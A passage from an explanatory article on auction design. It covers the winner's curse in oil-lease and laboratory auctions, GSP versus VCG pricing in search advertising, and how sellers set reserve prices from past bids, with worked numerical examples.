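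Kagel cites an earlier study by Hendricks, Porter and Bryan Boudreau that found average losses on tracts with seven or more bids. This can be consistent with the later result because a company doesn't know in advance how many rivals will bid. Most tracts drew fewer than six bids, so a company could allow correctly for the usual number and still overpay on a tract that turned out to be popular. The 2003 study avoids this problem by counting potential bidders, whom companies could identify beforehand by sending scouts to see which rivals were surveying an area.

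### In the laboratory, most beginners lose money

Thaler (1988) suggested that a teacher auction a jar of coins to a class. The average bid will probably be well below the value of the coins and the winning bid above it. Max Bazerman and William Samuelson had already run similar auctions with MBA students, using jars of coins and paper clips worth $8 each. The students' estimates averaged $5.13, but the winning bids averaged $10.01.

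John Kagel and Dan Levin tested whether bidders learn to avoid the winner's curse with practice. Their auctions work like the example with errors of up to 10. A computer or experimenter picks the true value at random, and each subject receives an estimate that is equally likely to fall anywhere within a known distance of it. Subjects start with some cash and have to stop when they have lost it all. After each auction they see the true value and everybody's bids and estimates. They can rule out a loss by bidding their estimate minus the largest possible error.

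In their first nine auctions, beginners lost an average of $2.57 per auction, when the equilibrium would have given the winner a profit of $1.90. Only 17% of the auctions were profitable, and about 40% of the subjects went bankrupt. Subjects who had taken part in an earlier experiment did better. In groups of three or four, the winner made $4.32 on average, more than half of the equilibrium profit of $7.48. But in groups of six or seven, similar subjects bid higher and lost $0.54, against an equilibrium profit of $4.82. Kagel concludes that people learn to cope with a particular situation without grasping the general principle.

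Robert Hansen and John Lott objected that reckless bidding could be rational for subjects who could not lose more than their starting cash. Kagel and Levin replied that a balance of $4.50 was enough to make overbidding unprofitable, and that 48 of their 50 bidders always had at least that much. If the objection were right, people should also have overbid most in small groups, but they overbid most in large ones. Other researchers found similar overbidding after almost eliminating bankruptcies.

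Kagel and Levin also ran a laboratory version of the drainage auctions, in which one bidder knew the true value. Inexperienced outsiders did not bid significantly more cautiously against this insider than against equals, and they lost $3.68 per win in groups of seven when their estimates were off by at most $6. In similar groups with estimates off by up to $18, highly experienced outsiders made $0.52 per win and insiders made $3.24. The results with experienced bidders look much more like the pattern in the Gulf of Mexico, but highly experienced subjects still earned well below the equilibrium profit in these experiments and usually bid too high.

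### Why oil companies might do better

Business experience alone doesn't explain the difference. Construction executives, who bid regularly in their work, fell for the winner's curse in the laboratory just as students did. They may have coped better at work because they knew the usual costs and rivals, without having a rule they could apply to an abstract game. UCLA Anderson Review describes a later experiment in which people overbid when the value of the prize was uncertain but bid close to equilibrium when the uncertainty was about a probability. How well people bid seems to depend heavily on the form in which they encounter the problem.

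The number of bidders probably matters more. Wildcat tracts drew an average of about 3.6 bids, and laboratory subjects with some experience also made money in groups of three or four. Even where seven or more large companies were potentially interested, most usually didn't bid.

Oil companies also had much more at stake. A bad sale could upset a company's budget for years, so it was worth paying statisticians to build a model. Three of the large bidders were consortia that pooled their expertise, which should have improved their estimates. Weak competition may have helped too, since companies that coordinate can make a profit without understanding the curse. Hendricks and colleagues left the small, occasional bidders out of their main tests, although beginners do worst in the laboratory.

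Fast learning is a less convincing explanation. The government announced all the bids, so a company could see at once how far its bid had exceeded the next one. But it could take five to ten years to find out what a tract was worth, by which time, Capen complained, the managers responsible had moved on. Kagel therefore expects people to learn more slowly in the field than in the laboratory, where bidders find out the item's value after every auction. Office politics can also undo a correction. A geologist at a major oil company told Kagel that when the bidding department cut its bids so far that the company was winning very few tracts, the geologists raised their estimates because they could not drill without tracts.

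## Search advertising: from unstable first-price auctions to second-price rules

Each time somebody searches for a phrase such as "car insurance", the search engine auctions the advertising positions on the results page. Advertisers bid an amount per click and pay only when somebody clicks. Their values for a click are close to private. An advertiser can find out within hours whether it bid too much, while an oil company may wait years. The advertiser can also change its bid as often as it likes. Kim and Pal (2024), in *Nonparametric estimation of sponsored search auctions and impact of Ad quality*, put projected worldwide spending on search advertising at $307 billion for 2024, the largest part of digital advertising.

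### Why Overture's bids moved in cycles

In the mid-1990s, websites sold advertising by the thousand views, through individually negotiated contracts that usually cost at least a few thousand dollars a month. In 1997 GoTo, later renamed Overture, began to sell positions next to search results by the click. It ranked ads by bid and charged each advertiser its own bid for every click, which made this a first-price auction with several prizes. Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz (2006), in *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction*, attribute its quick success to low entry costs, ease of use and transparency, but the bids never settled.

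Edelman and Ostrovsky (2007), in *Strategic bidder behavior in sponsored search auctions*, illustrate the instability of first-price auctions with two advertisers, who gain $0.60 and $0.80 from a click. The minimum bid is $0.05. If the $0.60 advertiser bids its full value, the $0.80 advertiser takes the top position by bidding $0.61. The $0.60 advertiser is now second whether it bids $0.60 or $0.05, so it drops to $0.05. The $0.80 advertiser then cuts its bid to $0.06, which is enough to stay on top. The top position is now cheap enough for the $0.60 advertiser to want it again, so it bids $0.07, the other bids $0.08, and they climb a penny at a time. When the $0.80 advertiser reaches $0.61, the $0.60 advertiser drops back to $0.05 and the cycle repeats.

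Each new bid is a best response to the rival's last bid, but no pair of fixed bids is a Nash equilibrium, because the top bidder wants to bid exactly one cent more than the second bidder, who then wants to outbid the top bidder.

Software made many of the bid increases. An advertiser could give Overture's "autobid" program a maximum price per click, and the program raised the bid one cent at a time to reach the best position within that limit. It lowered the bid whenever it could do so without losing the position. When two advertisers used such programs, a graph of their bids looked like the teeth of a saw. Edelman and Ostrovsky found this pattern for most keywords, most of the time, in Overture's data from 2002 and 2003.

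Under first-price rules, revenue also depended on how quickly advertisers could change their bids. Take two positions and three advertisers with values of $10, $4 and $2 per click. Suppose the $10 advertiser has a fast bidding robot and the others change their bids at most once a day. If the $2 advertiser bids $2.00, the $4 advertiser should bid $2.01, because the robot would immediately beat any higher bid and the $4 advertiser would pay more for the same second place. The robot then bids $2.02. Edelman and colleagues point out that the search engine would earn no more than $2.02 per click even if the top two advertisers valued clicks far more highly.

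### What the cycles cost

Suppose there is only one position. Call the lower of two advertisers' values V and the minimum bid ε. If the price climbs evenly from ε to V and then drops back, the search engine earns on average

(V + ε)/2

per click. Under a second-price rule both advertisers would bid their values and the search engine would earn V every time. With V = $0.60 and ε = $0.05, this is 32.5 cents against 60. The revenue equivalence theorem is no help here, since it compares auctions in equilibrium and these bids never reach one. The cycle also wastes the top position, because the advertiser who values it most holds it only about half the time.

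Real pages have more positions and more advertisers, so Edelman and Ostrovsky estimated the cost from data. Overture, by then part of Yahoo, gave them every bid in 1,000 of its top keyword markets from June 15, 2002 to June 14, 2003. They treated an advertiser's highest bid in a week as its value for that week. They calculated what the search engine would have earned under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism (VCG), in which each winner pays the loss it causes the other bidders and bidding one's true value is a dominant strategy. They assumed that the ad in second position gets 77.7% as many clicks as the top ad, and the ad in tenth position 7.8%.

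On keywords with ten or more bidders, VCG would have raised 7% more revenue on average than Overture actually earned. Over all keywords, the ratio of VCG revenue to actual revenue averaged only 0.66, so on most keywords the estimated VCG revenue was lower. Edelman and Ostrovsky considered the popular keywords more relevant because the number of bidders on valuable keywords was growing.

The researchers call both figures lower bounds because an advertiser's highest bid can be well below its value. Suppose the top position gets 100 clicks and the second gets 77.7. An advertiser that gains $0.60 per click earns about $43 in second place at the minimum bid of $0.05. In first place at a price of p per click, it earns 100 × ($0.60 − p), which is less than $43 once p passes about $0.17. If it stops raising its bid there, the researchers would record its value as $0.17 instead of $0.60. VCG charges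 winners according to the values of the advertisers below them, so underestimating those values lowers the estimate of VCG revenue without changing actual revenue.

The true ratio for all keywords could therefore be well above 0.66, but nobody can tell from these data whether it exceeds 1. Two things could also push the estimates up. If an advertiser's value changes during the week, its highest bid reflects its value at the peak. The calculation also assumes that advertisers would bid their full values under VCG, but the display advertisers in the Xandr study took weeks to adjust to a new rule.

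### Paying the next bid

Google introduced the generalized second-price auction (GSP) in February 2002. Each advertiser on a page pays one cent more than the bid ranked below it, which is the most an advertiser in a first-price auction would want to pay for the same position. Lowering a bid no longer saves money unless it also changes the position, so advertisers have less reason to keep adjusting their bids in response to each other. Overture soon adopted the rule too.

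GSP looks like a second-price auction, but it is not the same as VCG when a page has several positions. Take the advertisers with values of $10, $4 and $2 again, and suppose that the top position gets 200 clicks an hour and the second gets 100. All three bid their values. (Search engines add a cent to each price, which the example ignores.)

Under GSP, the $10 advertiser pays $4 for each of 200 clicks, for a total of $800. The $4 advertiser pays $2 for each of 100 clicks, for a total of $200.

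Under VCG, each winner pays the total amount the other advertisers would gain if it left. Without the $10 advertiser, the $4 advertiser would move up and get 100 more clicks, worth $400. The $2 advertiser would get 100 clicks instead of none, worth $200. The $10 advertiser therefore pays $600. Without the $4 advertiser, only the $2 advertiser would gain, again $200, so the $4 advertiser pays $200.

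In this example, no advertiser gains by departing from truthful bidding under GSP. The $10 advertiser earns (10 − 4) × 200 = $1,200 in the top position and would earn only (10 − 2) × 100 = $800 in the second. But if the second position got 199 clicks, the $10 advertiser would do better by bidding $3. It would drop to second, lose one click, pay $2 per click instead of $4, and earn (10 − 2) × 199 = $1,592.

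| Clicks in the two positions | GSP with truthful bids | VCG |
|---|---|---|
| 200 and 100 | $800 and $200 | $600 and $200 |
| 200 and 199 | $800 and $398 | $402 and $398 |

VCG removes this temptation. With 199 clicks in second position, it charges the top advertiser $402, which is $4 for the one click the $4 advertiser loses and $398 for the clicks the $2 advertiser loses. The $10 advertiser earns $1,598 on top, slightly more than the $1,592 it could earn in second position. Google's advertising materials said its auction "uses Nobel Prize-winning economic theory" and referred to Vickrey, but GSP lacks the main property of Vickrey's auction, that bidders can never gain by bidding something other than their true value.

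Google also ranks ads by more than their bids. It multiplies each bid by a quality score, at first simply the estimated chance that a user clicks on the ad. An advertiser pays the lowest price that would keep its position, which is the next weighted bid divided by its own score. Kim and Pal illustrate this with four advertisers and three positions:

| Position | Advertiser | Bid × quality score | Price per click |
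|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | $3 × 0.6 = 1.8 | 1.6 ÷ 0.6 = $2.67 |
| 2 | A | $2 × 0.8 = 1.6 | 1.2 ÷ 0.8 = $1.50 |
| 3 | D | $4 × 0.3 = 1.2 | 0.9 ÷ 0.3 = $3.00 |
| none | C | $1 × 0.9 = 0.9 | none |

D bids the most, gets the worst of the three positions and pays the highest price per click. This makes sense for the search engine because a high bid brings in little revenue if nobody clicks. Yahoo tested reserve prices as a way to raise revenue in a large experiment. The engine can also raise revenue by shrinking the differences between the scores, so that low-quality ads compete harder. Kim and Pal fitted a model to four months of Yahoo bids from 2008 and simulated such changes. In the simulations, revenue rose by between 8.5% and 24.3%, depending on the product category, at the expense of advertisers and consumers.

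### Many equilibria, and reasons to pick one

GSP usually has many Nash equilibria. In an example with two ad positions that receive 200 and 100 clicks, three advertisers value a click at $10, $4 and $2. If the $10 and $2 advertisers bid their values, the $4 advertiser can bid anything from just over $2 to $6, and nobody gains by changing their bid alone. The $4 advertiser pays $2 per click throughout this range, but its bid sets the price that the $10 advertiser pays, so the search engine could earn anything from about $400 to $1,200 from the top position.

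In equilibrium, the best position may not go to the advertiser who values it most. Börgers, Cox and colleagues (2008), in *Equilibrium Bids in Sponsored Search Auctions*, give an example in which three advertisers value a click at 16, 15 and 14 and compete for three positions that get 3, 2 and 1 clicks. Bids of 11, 9 and 7 are an equilibrium no matter which advertiser makes which bid.

Edelman and colleagues singled out one equilibrium, and so did Varian (2005), in *Position Auctions*, independently. In the example with values of $10, $4 and $2, the $4 advertiser bids $3. It earns (4 − 2) × 100 = $200 in second position, and would earn (4 − 3) × 200 = $200 on top at a price of $3, so $3 is the most it would pay to move up. The $10 advertiser then pays 200 × $3 = $600, exactly what it would pay under VCG. In general, an advertiser with value v bids

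b = v − r × (v − c),

where c is the next bid below and r is the number of clicks in its own position divided by the number one position higher. If the second position gets 199 clicks, the $4 advertiser bids $2.01 and the top advertiser pays $402, again the VCG payment. In this equilibrium the advertisers get the same positions and the same profits as under VCG, although they shade their bids and the payment rule is different.

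The choice of this equilibrium depends on how advertisers behave in repeated auctions. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that these auctions can have an enormous number of equilibria, some of which rely on advertisers punishing each other. They set these aside because the strategies are complicated and would need bidding software that search engines must authorize, and search engines would be unlikely to authorize it for collusion. They assume that advertisers have learned each other's values and that bids have settled, so that each bid is a best response to the others in the stage game.

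They add a condition called "locally envy-free", which means that no advertiser would gain by swapping places with the one just above. Suppose the $4 advertiser is bidding $2.50. It can raise its bid without paying more, and this raises the $10 advertiser's price. The most the $10 advertiser can do to retaliate is bid slightly less than the $4 advertiser, which would put the $4 advertiser on top at a price of about $2.50. But the $4 advertiser would earn $300 there instead of $200, so it keeps raising its bid until it reaches $3.

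This condition still allows the $4 advertiser to bid between $3 and $6. Among these equilibria, the bid of $3 gives the advertisers their highest profits and the search engine its lowest revenue. Varian finds it plausible because an advertiser who bids more could end up in the top position at a price that leaves it worse off. Edelman and colleagues instead imagine a clock showing a rising price, where each advertiser's bid is the price at which it drops out. The $2 advertiser would drop out at $2 and the $4 advertiser at $3. They prove that this game has only one equilibrium in which small changes in value cause small changes in bids. In that equilibrium, advertisers make the VCG payments whatever they believe about each other's values.

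Börgers and colleagues call the swapping argument "ad hoc" because a rival need not respond by bidding just below. They also point out that the rising clock is only one way to picture how advertisers reach an equilibrium. This objection seems logically right to me, but it leaves open whether real bids end up near that equilibrium anyway.

 

### How well actual bids fit

The theory can be checked because it requires the price of extra clicks to rise toward the top of the page. If it fell, some advertiser would be passing up cheap clicks to buy expensive ones. In the example, the second position costs $200 for 100 clicks, or $2 each, and moving to the top costs another $400 for 100 more clicks, or $4 each.

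Varian, who had discussed auction rules with Google's engineers since 2002, tested this on a random sample of 2,425 Google auctions from one day, each with at least five ads. Many did not fit the equilibrium exactly, so he calculated the smallest changes to the ads' quality scores that would make them fit. These changes averaged 5.8%, with a median of 4.8%. Varian concluded that the equilibrium describes the basic pattern of prices reasonably well. The result is hard to judge without knowing how large a change arbitrary bids would need, and data from a single day can't show whether an advertiser behaves consistently over time.

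Börgers and colleagues followed advertisers for longer, recording bids on Overture, which had switched to GSP by then, about every 15 minutes from February to May 2004 for the search terms Broadband, Flower, Loan, Outsourcing and Refinance. They tested whether all of an advertiser's bids could be best responses given fixed values per click, which could differ by position. Of the 71 advertisers who averaged a place in the top five, only 21 passed a basic version of this test, and those had made about three bids each. The 50 who failed had made 154 on average, and their bids were consistent for only 1.34 days at a time.

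Even among the observations that passed a fuller test, only 16% were consistent with a value per click that was the same in every position, as Varian and Edelman and colleagues assume. Nearly all were consistent with values that fell toward the bottom of the page. But the researchers had no click rates for individual advertisers and assumed that each position got 1.5 times as many clicks as the one below. An advertiser whose values changed, or who was slow to respond to a rival, would also fail the test.

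Athey and Nekipelov (2011), in *A Structural Model of Sponsored Search Advertising Auctions*, offer an explanation for part of the mismatch between the standard model and actual bids. An advertiser sets one bid that applies to many searches, while quality scores and the set of rivals change from one search to the next. Using Microsoft data on two search phrases, they first applied the standard model to each search separately. More than 25% of the auctions were inconsistent with it, and they found no advertiser with a single value that could explain its bid in every search. Even within a two-hour period, they could find such a value for only 5% of the ads.

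They then assumed that each advertiser chooses one bid for the whole range of searches it might face. A slightly higher bid wins a few more clicks on average, so the advertiser raises its bid until the cost of an extra click equals the click's value. The same reasoning underlies the bidding formula for first-price auctions, and under reasonable conditions it leads to a single equilibrium. The researchers estimated values from one week of data and used them to predict the search engine's revenue per search the following week. For one search phrase, the average squared error was 0.078, compared with 0.19 to 0.20 for the standard models. For the other, it was 0.116, compared with 0.16 to 0.20. The prediction was fairly easy, though, because bids changed little between the two weeks.

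Their estimates put the value of a click at two to three times its price. In *Online Ad Auctions*, Varian (2009) similarly estimated that search ads are worth 2 to 2.3 times what advertisers spend on them. Both estimates assume that advertisers bid well, so neither is evidence that they do.

When quality scores change, GSP and VCG no longer give the same result. Advertisers shade their bids by different amounts under GSP, so the ads sometimes appear in the wrong order. Athey and Nekipelov calculated that VCG would have raised 3.4% more revenue than GSP on one search phrase and about 11% less on the other. VCG would have increased the total value of the clicks to advertisers by 2.3% and 0.6%, respectively.

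Changes in quality scores may also explain why rankings kept changing after first-price auctions ended. Edelman and Ostrovsky checked the ads for ten search terms on Google and Yahoo about every seven minutes for nearly two weeks in 2005. The median time before a different ad took the top position was 14 minutes on both. They suspected that advertisers were still reacting to each other's bids, but they couldn't see the bids. On Google, a change in quality scores could reorder the ads even if no bid changed. Yahoo ignored click rates at the time, so the changes there need another explanation. Some advertisers may have dropped in and out as the search engine spread their budgets over the day.

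### What the companies chose

Google's engineers designed GSP in the fall of 2001, before economists had analysed it. A few months after the launch, Eric Veach, its main architect, worked out an auction in which advertisers should bid their true values, and Varian recognized it as VCG. Google considered switching to VCG in the summer of 2002 but decided against it, and *The VCG Auction in Theory and Practice* (Varian and Harris, 2014) explains why. The existing auction was growing so fast that it took up the engineers' time, VCG was harder to explain, and advertisers would have had to raise their bids.

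The example illustrates the last problem. Suppose the advertisers bid $10, $3 and $2 under GSP and keep those bids after a switch to VCG. The top advertiser's payment falls from $600 to $500, because VCG treats the second advertiser's $3 bid as its true value, which is $4. Revenue recovers only when that advertiser learns to bid $4.

In late 2012 Google adopted a version of VCG for contextual ads, which it chooses to match the text of a web page. By then it wanted to do more than rank ads. For example, it could get more clicks by enlarging one highly relevant ad and leaving out three mediocre ones. Pricing this was difficult under GSP but simple under VCG. Contextual ads also competed with display ads in second-price exchanges, where advertisers who had shaded their bids for GSP would have been at a disadvantage.

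VCG doesn't require the search engine to know in advance how many clicks each position will get. Varian and Harris show that the search engine can charge the top advertiser the second bid for each click on its own ad, then credit it for each click on a lower ad with the difference between that ad's bid and the next bid down. Suppose the truthful bids are $10, $4 and $2, and the top ad gets 200 clicks and the second ad 100. The charge is 200 × $4 = $800 and the credit is 100 × ($4 − $2) = $200, so the top advertiser pays $600. Facebook also used VCG for its ads, while Google kept GSP for search.

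GSP has since spread beyond search engines. *Pure-Strategy Equilibrium in the Generalized First-Price Auction* (Ostrovsky and Skrzypacz, 2024) reports that Amazon, DoorDash, Uber Eats, Instacart and Apple's App Store use it to sell prominent places in their listings. Google search still used it in 2024, but AdSense, Google's system for ads on other publishers' pages, had moved to first-price auctions.

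Ostrovsky and Skrzypacz show that first-price auctions for several positions can be stable. Overture ranked ads only by bid, so bidding one cent more than a rival guaranteed a higher position. If ranking also depends on quality scores that vary unpredictably between searches, an extra cent only slightly raises the chance of moving up, and bids can settle. In their simplest example, two advertisers each value a click at $1 and the second position gets 70% as many clicks as the first. Both bid about $0.18 in the first-price equilibrium, and the search engine earns over 60% more than under GSP, partly because the lower advertiser pays nothing under GSP when nobody ranks below it. The comparison is less clear-cut when advertisers' values differ, and the equilibrium disappears when the scores vary too little. Ostrovsky and Skrzypacz therefore suggest that first-price rules may suit display advertising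 better than search, where the query already reveals most of what the user wants.

Advertising in AI chatbots has so far followed the search model. *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (OpenAI, May 2026) announced that advertisers could bid per click for ads in ChatGPT. *Ads in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's help page for advertisers, describes a second-price auction that weights bids by relevance and recommends a starting maximum bid of $3 to $5 per click. If only one ad can appear, GSP and VCG are the same auction, and an advertiser with a fixed relevance score and no budget limit can bid what a click is worth to it. If several ads compete for better and worse positions, the advertiser again has to know whether GSP or VCG sets the price.

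## Setting reserve prices from past bids

In a second-price auction, an item can sell for far less than the winner would have paid. If one bidder values it at 10 and the only rival at 1, the seller receives 1. A reserve price of 6 would raise that to 6, but the seller would get nothing whenever every bidder valued the item below 6.

### The best reserve price

Suppose a seller who has no use for an item offers it in a second-price auction, and each bidder's private value is drawn independently from the same distribution. F(r) is the probability that a value is below r, and f(r) is the density of values at r.

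Suppose the seller raises the reserve from r by one cent. If two or more bidders have values above r, the extra cent changes nothing, because the second-highest bid sets the price. So pick one bidder and suppose that all the others have values below r. With probability 1 − F(r), this bidder's value is above r, and the seller earns one cent more. With probability f(r) times one cent, it lies within that cent, and the seller loses a sale at price r. The gain and the loss balance when 1 − F(r) = r × f(r), which gives

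r = (1 − F(r))/f(r).

The number of bidders has dropped out. Rivals affect how often the reserve matters, but not which reserve is best, so the seller should choose the price it would ask if it were selling to one customer at a fixed price. By revenue equivalence, the same reserve is best in a first-price auction. (For some irregular distributions several prices meet the condition, and the seller has to compare them.)

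If values are uniform on 0 to 1, then F(r) = r and f(r) = 1, so the best reserve is 0.5. With two bidders, both values are below 0.5 a quarter of the time and the item goes unsold. Half the time only one is above 0.5, and that bidder pays the reserve. In the remaining quarter both are above, and the winner pays the lower value, which averages 2/3. Average revenue is 0.25 + 0.167 = 0.417, compared with 0.333 without a reserve.

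| Bidders | Revenue without a reserve | Revenue with a reserve of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.417 |
| 3 | 0.500 | 0.531 |
| 6 | 0.714 | 0.717 |

As with bids, small errors near the optimum cost little. With two bidders, any reserve between 0.4 and 0.6 earns at least 0.405. Larger errors cost much more when the reserve is too high than when it is too low. A reserve of 0.25 keeps half of the possible gain over having no reserve, while a reserve of 0.75 loses all of it, so a seller who is unsure should choose a lower reserve.

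The table also shows that another bidder is worth more than the best reserve. Three bidders without a reserve bring in 0.500, and two bidders with the best reserve bring in 0.417. Jeremy Bulow and Paul Klemperer proved in 1996 that this holds in general if the bidders are alike and the distribution is regular. When a third bidder joins two others, the seller could run the best auction for the first two and give the item to the newcomer for free if it didn't sell. This earns exactly what the best auction with two bidders earns, and the item always changes hands. Among auctions that always sell the item, a second-price auction with no reserve earns the most, so with three bidders it earns at least as much as the best auction with two.

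The added bidder has to be as serious as the others, which can be hard to arrange. A reserve costs nothing to set, and a seller who has found another bidder can still use one.

### Why the reserve matters more on a search page

With six bidders, a reserve price brings little benefit to a seller with one item, but much more to a search engine that sells several advertising positions at once.

The three advertisers in the earlier example value a click at $10, $4 and $2 and compete for positions with 200 and 100 clicks. In the GSP equilibrium that matches VCG, the top two pay $600 and $200. If the search engine sets a reserve of $3 a click, the $2 advertiser drops out and the $4 advertiser pays $300 instead of $200. The $4 advertiser now makes less profit in second position, so it is willing to pay more to move up, and it bids $3.50 instead of $3. This raises the top advertiser's bill from $600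 to $700, although its original price of $3 a click already met the reserve.

The reserve also matters more because the lowest positions have little competition. Suppose six advertisers have values drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, and five positions get 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 clicks. Without a reserve, the price of the last position is the lowest of the six values, which averages 1/7. A reserve of 0.5 raises the page's average revenue by 25%, from 5.00 to 6.25. If the same six advertisers competed for one position, the gain would be 0.3%. Adding a seventh advertiser instead of a reserve would also raise the page's average revenue to 6.25.

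### Yahoo's experiment

In 2008 Yahoo tested this theory on 461,648 search keywords, all with a reserve price of 10 cents per click (Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2023, *Reserve Prices in Internet Advertising Auctions*). Ostrovsky and Schwarz estimated the distribution of advertisers' values for each keyword from past bids and calculated the best reserve. Yahoo then changed the reserve on 95% of the keywords and left the other 5%, about 23,000, at 10 cents for comparison. It moved reserves only about halfway from 10 cents to the estimated optimum, which limited the damage if an estimate was too high.

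Revenue per keyword rose by 12.85% relative to the control group, but this figure depends heavily on a few keywords. Excluding one control keyword reduces the increase to about 8%. That keyword's reserve had not changed, so its revenue must have dropped sharply for some other reason, which made the treated keywords look better by comparison. Excluding the most-searched 0.1% of keywords reduces the increase to 3.8%.

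The lowest figure, 3.8%, is probably the best guide to the effect on an ordinary keyword. But search engines earn much of their money from popular keywords, and the reserves may really have worked better there, so 3.8% could understate what Yahoo gained. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Even a 3.8% gain is large for a change that costs almost nothing, especially as Yahoo went only halfway and already had a reserve.

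Revenue fell on keywords whose estimated best reserve was low. The formula assumes that an advertiser whose value is above the new reserve will raise its bid to stay on the page. On a cheap keyword, that may not be worth an advertiser's time. Suppose the reserve goes from 10 to 13 cents, and some advertisers bidding 12 cents don't respond, although a click is worth 20 cents to them. The search engine gains 3 cents on each click it still sells at the minimum price and loses 10 cents on each click it no longer sells. Revenue falls if it loses more than 23% of the clicks it had been selling at the minimum price. If the reserve goes from 10 to 30 cents, it can lose two thirds of them and still break even. The estimates are also least reliable for cheap keywords, because the 10-cent reserve had kept out every advertiser with a lower value, so those advertisers don't appear in the past bids.

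### Display advertising

A publisher selling display advertisements usually sells each slot in a separate auction, so the argument about several positions doesn't apply. But a slot may attract few serious bidders, so the gain from a reserve price can still be large.

Choi and Mela (2018), in *Display Advertising Pricing in Exchange Markets*, ran 12 experiments with one of the ten largest publishers in the United States, which had no reserve prices. They matched pairs of similar advertising slots and set a reserve on one slot in each pair, chosen at random, for about six weeks in late 2017. They calculated the reserves from a simple model in which every advertiser bids its true value in each second-price auction. Revenue rose by 32% on average. The published version, *Optimizing Reserve Prices in Display Advertising Auctions*, reports 35%.

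Advertisers bid more when the reserve went up, which the simple model did not predict. In theory, a reserve below a bidder's value should not change the bid, because bidding one's value remains a dominant strategy. Choi and Mela explain the increase by assuming that some advertisers need to show their ad a minimum number of times. A higher reserve makes these advertisers lose some auctions, so they bid above their value in others to reach the minimum. Choi and Mela estimate that this constraint affected 19% of advertisers without a reserve and 32% with one, and that those advertisers bid 20% and 25% above their values, respectively.

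On this account, the reserves in the experiment were 27% lower than the best ones, and allowing for the constraint would add about nine percentage points to the gain. A final experiment supported the revised model, as revenue tended to be highest near its recommended reserves.

*Auction Design for ROI-Constrained Buyers* (Golrezaei, Lobel and Paes Leme, 2018) reports the opposite response in an experiment on Google's exchange, AdX. In auctions with randomly chosen reserves, a significant set of buyers bid less when the reserve was higher. The paper attributes this to buyers who need a minimum return on what they spend. For example, suppose a buyer values each slot at 10 and must pay no more than 5 on average, and the highest rival bid is equally often 2, 4, 6 or 8. The buyer can bid 10, win every slot and pay 5 on average. With a reserve of 4, the same bid would cost 5.5 on average, so the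 buyer has to bid below 8 and give up the most expensive slots.

Both studies suggest that reserves affect revenue in ways the basic model misses, and that the effect depends on buyers' constraints. A seller therefore can't rely on the formula alone and has to try a reserve and see how the bids change.

### Learning the reserve from data

A seller with many past auctions can skip the distribution and ask what each possible reserve would have earned. The calculation needs only the two highest bids. If the second-highest bid is above the reserve, the reserve makes no difference. If only the highest bid is above, the winner pays the reserve, and if neither is, there is no sale. Here are five past auctions with truthful bids:

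| Reserve | Bids 10 and 4 | 7 and 6 | 6 and 1 | 9 and 8 | 3 and 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 6 | 1 | 8 | 2 | 21 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 8 | 3 | 24 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 0 | 26 |
| 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 22 |
| 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 18 |

The best choice is 6, but with so few auctions, that result depends on one bidder who happened to bid exactly 6. In *The Simple Empirics of Optimal Online Auctions*, Coey, Larsen and colleagues (2018) recommend a simple way to estimate reserves in markets with large amounts of data, where traditional methods would take a lot of work, and illustrate it with eBay auctions.

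When bidders differ, the formula gives each one a different reserve. The publisher in Choi and Mela's study refused to do this because it wanted to treat advertisers equally and keep its prices simple. A seller who uses personal reserves has to decide when to apply them. In *A Field Guide to Personalized Reserve Prices*, Paes Leme, Pál and Vassilvitskii (2016) distinguish "lazy" reserves, where the seller picks the highest bidder and then checks that bidder's reserve, from "eager" reserves, where the seller first removes everyone who has not met their reserve. If A bids 10 with a reserve of 12, and B bids 6 with a reserve of 5, the lazy version sells nothing and the eager version sells to B for 5.

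Eager reserves always create at least as much total value as lazy ones, but finding the best eager reserves is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. They are also hard to test, because the effect of one bidder's reserve can depend on the other bidders' reserves. Suppose A bids 10 and B bids 6. With no reserves, A pays 6. An eager reserve of 7 for B removes B, so A pays nothing, and a test of B's reserve alone would show a loss of 6. But if A already has a reserve of 9, A pays 9 with or without B, and B's reserve loses no revenue. Lazy reserves avoid this problem because each one affects only the auctions in which its own bidder bids the most.

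### Bidders who know that the seller is learning

All of these methods assume that past bids honestly reflect values. But if bidders know that current bids determine future reserve prices, they have a reason to bid less.

Suppose a seller meets one buyer on two days. The buyer values each day's item equally, and the seller knows only that this value is uniform on 0 to 1. The seller asks 0.5 on the first day and, if the buyer accepts, 0.5 again on the second. If the buyer refuses, the seller concludes that the value is below 0.5 and asks 0.25, which would be the best price for such a buyer.

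A buyer with a value of 0.6 who buys on both days gains 0.1 each time, or 0.2 in total. The same buyer gains 0.35 by refusing on the first day and paying 0.25 on the second. Every buyer with a value below 0.75 does better by refusing on the first day. The seller expects to earn 0.5625 over the two days, but earns 0.375. It would have earned 0.5 by ignoring what it learned and asking 0.5 on both days.

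How serious this is depends on who the buyers are. A typical eBay buyer takes part in only a few auctions, as Nedelec and colleagues point out, and has no reason to think about future reserves. The large buying platforms in display advertising have a strong reason to consider them. If the seller has committed to a known way of calculating reserves, these platforms may have the advantage, because they can choose their bids to influence the reserves.

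One remedy is to set each bidder's reserve from the other bidders' bids. Bidding low then lowers only the rivals' reserves, so the bidder gains nothing from it. This works well when there are many similar bidders, because the others' bids are a good guide to what each would pay. If one bidder values the slots far more than anybody else does, the rivals' bids are little help in estimating what that bidder would pay. A bidder might also deliberately bid too high to raise the rivals' reserves and push them out of later auctions.

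Sellers can also take advantage of buyers' impatience. If the buyer with a value of 0.6 gives tomorrow's profit a quarter of the weight of today's, buying on both days is worth 0.125 and refusing first is worth 0.0875, so the buyer accepts. In 2013, Kareem Amin and colleagues studied such buyers, who care about the future but less than the seller does. Sellers can get a similar effect by waiting before they use new data, because the buyer then has to wait longer for the reward for bidding low.

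The third remedy, which follows from the two-day example, is to announce a reserve and keep it. The seller gives up the chance to learn from bids, but buyers can't manipulate the reserve. Sellers can compromise by changing reserves rarely and calculating them from the bids of so many bidders that no one bidder has much influence.

The field experiments can't show how serious this problem is. Choi and Mela's reserves were in place for 46 days, so advertisers had little time to find out how the publisher chose them. The gains might shrink as large buyers learn, or grow as advertisers who dropped out come back.

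### Can the bidders trust the seller?

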